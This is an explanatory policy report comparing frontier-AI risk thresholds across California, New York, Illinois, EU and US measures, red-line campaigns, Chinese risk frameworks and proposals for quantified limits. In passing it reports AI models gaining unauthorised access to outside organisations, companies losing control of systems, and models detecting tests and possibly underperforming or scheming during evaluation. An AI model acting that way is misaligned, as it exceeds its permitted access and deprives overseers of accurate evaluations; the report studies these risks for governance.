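California's baseline is fairly strict. A company may disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers because a competitor's chatbot also gives them.

### What California punishes

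Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds and must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. No state official has to approve the thresholds, and the law does not require a company to stop at any particular level of risk.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish the required documents, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or does not comply with its own framework. The penalty for not complying with a framework is the biggest change from the Seoul pledge, which had no penalties. If a company firmly promises in its framework to halt development at a certain threshold, continuing past it now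 violates state law.

The company can still change the promise without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It could also avoid making a firm promise, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the publicity from a lawsuit may be the stronger deterrent.

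California officials will receive more information than the public does. Companies must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. From 2027, another state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so no review of the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds is scheduled.

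### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, its harm figure was at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned some key definitions with California's, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

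Illinois modelled its law substantially on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The three laws differ most clearly in timing and outside checks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
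| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier, in 2028.

Auditors in Illinois will check whether developers comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This should make it easier to verify that a company has kept its promises. But auditing compliance does not involve judging the limit itself, so two companies whose limits differ by a factor of 100 could both pass if each followed its own framework.

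New York's amended frontier AI law gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator may therefore be able to demand more precise frameworks without new legislation. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that companies still explain their own approach to setting thresholds for catastrophic risk.

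### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code but Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

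The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each of these, a company works through five steps:

1. It defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level.
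2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies why this method works.
3. It tests the model, describes how harm could come about, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
4. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people manage to get around.
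5. It proceeds only if it finds that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it withholds, restricts or recalls the model as necessary.

A hypothetical company has three tiers for biological weapons: explaining standard laboratory methods, guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, and designing a new pathogen. Its latest model reaches the second tier. The company accepts the risk at this tier if no more than 10% of attempts to get such help succeed, and its testers succeed 6% of the time. As a safety margin, it assumes that real attackers will succeed twice as often as its testers, or 12% of the time. It therefore cannot release the model until its safeguards bring the testers' success rate down to 5%.

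The Code requires several things that researchers found missing from most company frameworks, including a safety margin and a judgement about the overall risk. It also requires an estimate of probability, which can be a word such as "moderate". The Commission's examples include a template with blank ranges for percentages and for damage in euros.

In the example, the company chose both the 10% figure and the doubling of its testers' success rate. The Code does not define acceptable risk, so each signatory decides what "acceptable" means and has to justify that its criteria keep risk at that level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees value in making companies choose in advance, because a company then cannot adjust its tolerance to suit a model it is about to release. Companies may still update their frameworks if they record how and why, so this constraint works only if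 someone reads the changes critically.

The Code also has a baseline that changes as more capable models are openly released, since a company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. There is little point in guarding the weaker model, but the rule means that a single careless open release can remove a security duty for other developers.

### When the AI Office disagrees

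The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. For each model, a signatory must give the office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so the signatory must inform the office of its decision but doesn't need the office's approval.

If the office is not convinced, it can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. When it finds a breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk, it can require stronger safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or order the company to withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than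 €9 billion. If a company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

These powers let a public authority overrule a company's judgement about its own risk, which neither the Seoul pledge nor California's law allows. But if the office thought 10% was too high in the example above, it would have no official figure to cite, so it would have to show that the company had not done enough to reduce the risk. The company could reply that it had followed every step of the Code. The office would need strong technical staff to win that argument, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small.

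The European Commission's powers to enforce AI Act obligations took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says that "technical compliance dialogues" are its first tool of choice and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

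Over the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The AI Office then sent requests to both companies because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, but legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied to the incidents, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026, citing Euronews). The Commission's procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

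In November the Commission was still gathering information, asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories noted that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which they wanted the EU to be able to verify. No company has yet had to defend its idea of acceptable risk against a regulator's in public, but the powers are four months old, and it is too early to call the system a failure.

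### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The US government had meanwhile taken two models off the market without using any law on AI risk. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

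No published threshold appears to have governed the withdrawal. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing system and cites no statute that would allow one, according to Just Security, a legal forum. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government did not finalise the framework until early August, nearly two months after the withdrawal, and declined to publish it. In November the government was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

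Outsiders therefore can't tell what level of risk the government considered too high, or what had changed by the time the models returned. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* leaves open whether a published number or a classified assessment of capabilities triggers a review. It argues that either trigger should only be a screen that leads to proper tests.

A government can publish the level of risk it will accept and still keep its test questions secret. There are reasons for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what made a model dangerous could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact trigger might design a model to stay just under it. Export controls are a poor substitute for a limit on risk because they regulate who may receive a technology. A ban on foreign users does nothing to stop an American from misusing the same model.

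The European Commission works through published steps, but it was still asking questions months after the summer's incidents. The US Commerce Department quickly made Anthropic withdraw a new model, but outsiders could not examine or challenge the criteria it used.

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law instead. Two days before the withdrawal, it had proposed mandatory independent safety tests and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks,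 an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit, often by adding costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can pay for compliance more easily than most. But the June version covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research, so the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A bigger danger may be that officials use a broad blocking power against companies they dislike, which would be harder if the law stated how much risk justifies a block.

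### The probability that legislators left out

| Part of the test | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | US withdrawal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in countable units | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None; four named kinds of risk | None published |
| Maximum probability | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | None; the company sets its own criteria | None published |
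| Period and scope | No period; a single incident | No period; each risk from a model, and its overall risk | No period published; two models from one company |
| Decision | Follow the company's own framework | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Withdraw the models |

California's law specifies the harm and the EU's Code specifies the decision, so a legislature that combined them would need to add only the two remaining parts, a probability and a period. For example, it could forbid a company from releasing a model whose chance of contributing to an incident as large as those in California's law is above 0.01% a year. The model in the invented example, at 0.1%, would exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

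The main obstacle is again that the estimates are unreliable. In a dispute, each side would hire experts, and a judge would have to choose between estimates that might differ by a factor of a hundred. A company could also stop improving its safeguards once its risk was below the 0.01% ceiling.

Under existing laws, a California court deciding whether a risk is "material", or an official in Brussels deciding whether it is "acceptable", must judge both how likely the harm is and how much likelihood is too much. If elected legislators set a maximum likelihood in the statute, courts and officials would still have to estimate how likely the harm is, but they would no longer have to decide how much is too much.

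## Civil-society calls for red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to draw red lines, which prohibit a capability, behaviour or use of AI outright, rather than set a maximum likelihood of disaster. A government can ban something without estimating how often it would lead to disaster. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree on a few prohibitions than on an acceptable level of risk.

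### The Beijing statement

The idea of red lines predates the Seoul pledge. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, reports that participants in the first meeting recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them, along with all its copies.

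The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, ten weeks before the Seoul summit. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

1. be able to copy itself, improve itself or build similarly capable systems without explicit human approval and help;
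2. act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

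The fifth line protects the rest, because tests for the other four are worthless if a model can reliably fool the testers.

Three of the lines limit what a system can do, even if it never uses the ability. On that reading, OpenAI's Astra probably crossed the fourth line in 2026, when it turned previously unknown flaws in well-protected software into working attacks. The Beijing scientists made no exception for models with good safeguards, so a strict reader would conclude that OpenAI should not have built Astra, let alone released it.

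A more lenient reader could dispute this, because the list depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". For each word, somebody has to decide how much is too much, and company frameworks have the same difficulty with "meaningful" uplift.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show convincingly that their models will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests, "quantitative guarantees" or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers must demonstrate this to their national authorities.

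On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials were enthusiastic but mentions no commitment to adopt the list.

### The Global Call and its deadline

On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting of the UN General Assembly. The organisers were CHAI and two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Those numbers later rose to more than 300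 and 90. The signatories include senior staff at companies whose models the red lines would restrict, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) signed as an organisation.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its organisers give ten examples but do not endorse any of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the details. Six concern what people do with AI:

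- letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- passing AI off as a human;
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children;
- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion.

The other four concern the systems themselves:

- the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
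- help with weapons of mass destruction;
- the ability to replicate or significantly improve without human authorisation;
- systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

The World Economic Forum (2025) makes the same distinction between harmful uses and harmful autonomous behaviour.

Small differences between the Global Call's examples and the Beijing wording would matter in practice. The Beijing scientists would allow self-improvement only with human approval and help, while the Global Call's example requires only authorisation. If a company's managers authorised a research programme that AI systems ran entirely on their own, the programme would cross the Beijing line but not the Global Call's. The Global Call's cyber example also prohibits only an "uncontrolled release", so OpenAI could argue that releasing Astra with filters and monitoring was allowed.

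The Global Call's signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that are already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own plan is much more modest. By that date, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a ministerial statement in which a group of willing countries launched talks on a treaty.

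With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted. The organisers had hoped that countries would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the declaration there contained none, and the Paris Call in November set no common limits. The nearest thing to progress is on autonomous weapons, where governments agreed at a UN arms conference on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). They have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

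American opposition is an obstacle, though perhaps not to every kind of red line. At the General Assembly in 2025, the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, but President Trump also promised there to pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and helped lead the campaign, takes this promise as a sign that the United States has not rejected all international norms.

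### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The campaigners left open how to test a model against a red line. Two Chinese organisations, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, had proposed a method in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework combines red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, with yellow lines, which give early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already used a yellow line, proposing basic tests for models below it and much stricter safety checks for those above it.

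Assessors decide where the lines go by considering together the environment in which people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and what the model makes possible. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only vetted laboratories can use it. Assessors then place the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, developers suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

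Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line.

| Area | Zone |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
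| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Could not rule out yellow for most |
| Collusion between AI systems | Not rated |

The results are useful because they separate areas where models were well short of the early warning from those where they had passed it. They are less reassuring about the most capable models. The laboratory tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the more capable Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released two months earlier with extra safeguards because of biological risk. The biological results were also the least certain, and the researchers said they would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

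The biological red line is vague. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes it as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A search engine lowers those barriers slightly, so assessors have to decide how large a reduction is intolerable.

The findings also went out of date quickly. The laboratory's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), covered 13 newer models. In simulated hacking contests, models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. The update's overview of risks no longer assigns zones. Less than six months after the update came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had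 reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a companion framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the red and yellow lines but adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three considerations exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is over the threshold today could therefore fall below it in two years, once hospitals and power companies have better defences.

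This is sensible risk management, but it is far from a prohibition "under any circumstances". If a country with strong defences finds a model tolerable and the developer publishes its weights, people in countries with weak defences are exposed to it too. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the standard of the least prepared country.

If assessors move an open-weight model into the red zone after release, the only option left is to help others defend themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make by retraining the model, and to set a lower limit for open-weight models than for those that stay on a company's servers. They recommend releasing yellow-zone models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving access first to vetted security partners and then to other users before publishing the weights.

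### Limits on AI that improves itself

By September 2026, the campaign had narrowed its most urgent demand to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Segerie had earlier explained that the Global Call included a red line on self-improvement but none on superintelligence itself because he wanted to stop the systems that would come before it.

On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises events on AI safety for diplomats, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that independent experts verify. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including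 those that only their own staff use. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission.

The organisations do not propose a threshold, and the companies' existing thresholds would be hard to merge. Anthropic's is twice the 2018–2024 pace of progress, and OpenAI's numerical indicator is five times the 2024 pace. If the two baselines were equal, a company progressing at three times that baseline pace would be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's. Governments would have to choose a figure and, for a ban that lasts only until self-improvement is safe, decide what counts as safe. For now, companies judge themselves, as Anthropic did in November when it announced it had met its research threshold.

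Some developers now accept that governments may need to prohibit certain capabilities. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for an evidence-based discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities "off-limits". The wording is cautious, but the paper also has a chapter on legal limits on developing and using such capabilities. Microsoft cites recent incidents in which companies lost control of their systems.

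Microsoft proposes "graduated boundaries" for AI research. People could still direct research with AI assistance, but safeguards and limits would tighten as systems became more autonomous and capable. For other dangers, legislators would give officials powers in advance. Officials would first demand information and tests, and could later restrict access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models.

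A series of steps is easier to apply than a single red line because officials do not have to choose between doing nothing and banning a model. But somebody must then decide how much risk justifies each step, a question that red lines are meant to avoid.

### A limit of zero

Of the four parts of a quantified acceptable-risk level, red lines define scope best. The Beijing lines and the Global Call would apply to every AI system in the world, with no end date, whereas a limit for one model or company lets risks add up as more developers reach it. Red lines also attach a clear decision, which is to prohibit the system or use. They define harm less precisely, since "serious financial losses" doesn't specify an amount.

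If something must never happen under any circumstances, its maximum acceptable probability is implicitly zero. This avoids an argument about whether 0.1% or 0.01% is tolerable, but no test can show that a probability is zero.

A hypothetical law bans models that can copy themselves to another machine without permission. Testers give a model 50 chances to do it, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would still have about an 8% chance of failing all 50 (0.95⁵⁰). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 failures in a row, and for 0.01% they need about 30,000. Somebody must therefore decide what success rate counts as being "able" to copy itself and how confident the testers must be, and those two numbers set the limit in practice, even if the law's ban is absolute.

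The calculation also assumes that the model performs to its full ability during testing. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even 30,000 failures could understate what a model can do.

Advocates of red lines have a good partial reply. The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers, which settles what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator had to prove that a model could copy itself, the model could go on sale after 50 failures. Under the scientists' rule, it would stay off the market until the tests were good enough for the developer to prove that it could not. The number would still matter, but the public would no longer bear the risk created by the uncertainty. However, some safe models would never reach the market, and developers would object to having to prove a negative.

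The Global Call's organisers also propose an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that companies would not assess their own compliance. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends monitoring incidents and using them to refine and enforce the red lines. Incidents are better evidence of what systems do in the real world than tests are, but they come too late when the harm must not happen even once.

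To show that agreement is possible, the organisers cite Cold War treaties between rivals, including the Biological Weapons Convention. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The biological convention has no body to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The chemical convention has worked better, partly because inspectors can count and destroy a stockpile. A model's abilities are harder to inspect than a stockpile, and a developer can copy the model's weights in minutes.

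### Capabilities with legitimate uses

A ban is easiest to justify when the prohibited thing has no good use. Few people would defend an AI system that copies itself without permission, or one that can launch nuclear weapons on its own. Most of the capabilities in company frameworks, however, also have good uses. Liu and colleagues describe a "dual-use dilemma" in cybersecurity, because attackers and the engineers who repair flaws need the same skill to find them. A model's knowledge of how viruses spread can likewise help people design a vaccine or a weapon. If governments banned these capabilities, defenders and researchers would lose them, while criminals and hostile states might obtain them anyway.

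*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that developers who ban specific outputs add new prohibitions only after something has gone wrong, because nobody can list every dangerous answer in every wording and context. It recommends instead drawing red lines around the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs.

Supporters of red lines can answer that the law already regulates dual-use technology by banning certain purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may make a toxic chemical for peaceful purposes if the type and quantity suit those purposes, but nobody may make it for a weapon. Several of the Global Call's examples follow this model. A government can, for instance, forbid its army to use weapons without human control while leaving the underlying software legal.

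This works well when the government can identify and punish the user, as it can with an army, a hospital or a large company. It helps much less against an anonymous group making a pathogen, because the harm may have happened by the time the police learn of the group's purpose. For those risks, a government has to restrict the model or who can use it.

The cyber example in the Global Call suggests that this line is hard to draw. The proposed ban would cover the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws so quickly that it "systematically outpaces" defenders' repairs. Whether a model does this depends on how fast defenders work, and they may be using the same model. To apply the ban, officials would have to estimate how many attacks would succeed with and without the model on the market.

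## Attempts to put numbers on the limit

Some researchers have tried to make that kind of estimate for the thresholds in company frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed minimum limits that all developers would share and outsiders could check. A company could still set stricter ones. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the leaders of the campaign for red lines, came up with the idea for the project. Other people have directly proposed a specific maximum for the yearly chance of catastrophe.

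### From attempts to dollars

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues measure danger as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack = expected harm per year.

The calculation subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it, adds up the differences for all types of attack, and multiplies the total by an exposure factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 2 if anyone can download the weights, 1 if anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, and almost zero if the model never leaves the company.

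The cyber calculation starts from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For example, they assume that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details through deceptive messages, that 10% succeed and that each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. In their calculation, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

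| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added harm if anyone can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
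| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This is consistent with their appendix, which puts the added harm under public access at $67.9 billion a year, since $1 billion is 1.47% of that total. The inputs to the calculation could still be wrong.

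By the same method, publishing the weights would add $135.8 billion a year, and public access with stronger safety filters would add $39.3 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion, and the only other option below $1 billion is keeping the model inside the company. The estimate for vetted customers depends on how well vetting works, and would rise to about $1.3 billion if exposure were four times as high as assumed for every group of attackers.

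### A trigger based on a simulated attack

The proposal would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, rather than using the $1 billion figure as the trigger.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
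| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues argue that the first completions mark a real change in ability, and that "any completion" is easier to defend as a limit than a particular success rate, such as 5%. That limit also doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures being right.

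The dollar calculation would have made a poor trigger. Under its assumptions, a public model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes. All six models would therefore exceed a $1 billion limit, so the limit could not distinguish GPT-4o from Mythos Preview.

The design of the test affects how strict the trigger is. Models do better when they can process more text. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The proposal sets the budget at 100 million. It also requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, without specifying a number. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of completing the attack at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99% chance in 100.

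Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to guard against a lucky success. This adds no protection with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero and so meets the requirement.

Both April models would have reached this floor, and sharing it would remove an inconsistency between their developers' policies. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, which brought extra safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to reach.

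Companies could not use the proposed floor to decide when to stop, because the leading models had passed it before the proposal appeared. Anterola and colleagues sketch higher floors for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-protected targets, but give no threshold scores for either. They also want companies to consider the floors when setting their own thresholds, and to base release decisions on a wider assessment. No existing authority could enforce a common floor.

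### No floor for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but they do not think the evidence supports a floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while several later stages depend more on materials and practical skill.

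In a hypothetical attack, a model that raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100% can only double the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while one that raises the chance of success at a later stage from 1% to 10% multiplies the overall chance by ten. Existing tests mostly measure the early stages, and models already score close to the maximum on some of these tests.

Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers a whole attack, has outside validation and still distinguishes between strong models. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but outsiders cannot repeat them. In one series of trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a limit of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The differences may be due to chance, because the groups were small, or Opus 4.6 may have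 detected the test and given less help than it could.

Analysts also have almost nothing to check their estimates against, because sophisticated biological attacks have been rare. A badly wrong biological estimate could go unnoticed for decades, whereas a cyber estimate should eventually conflict with crime figures. Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future floor might look like. Experts would estimate a model's effect at each stage, and a simulation would combine their answers. The floor would apply if the results showed at least a one-in-ten chance (measured at the 90th percentile) of exceeding a set ratio, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, and if the gains came from the practical stages.

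### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research could make many other dangers worse, but it has no single path to harm that analysts could break into steps, so Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the pace of progress. A model crosses it if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

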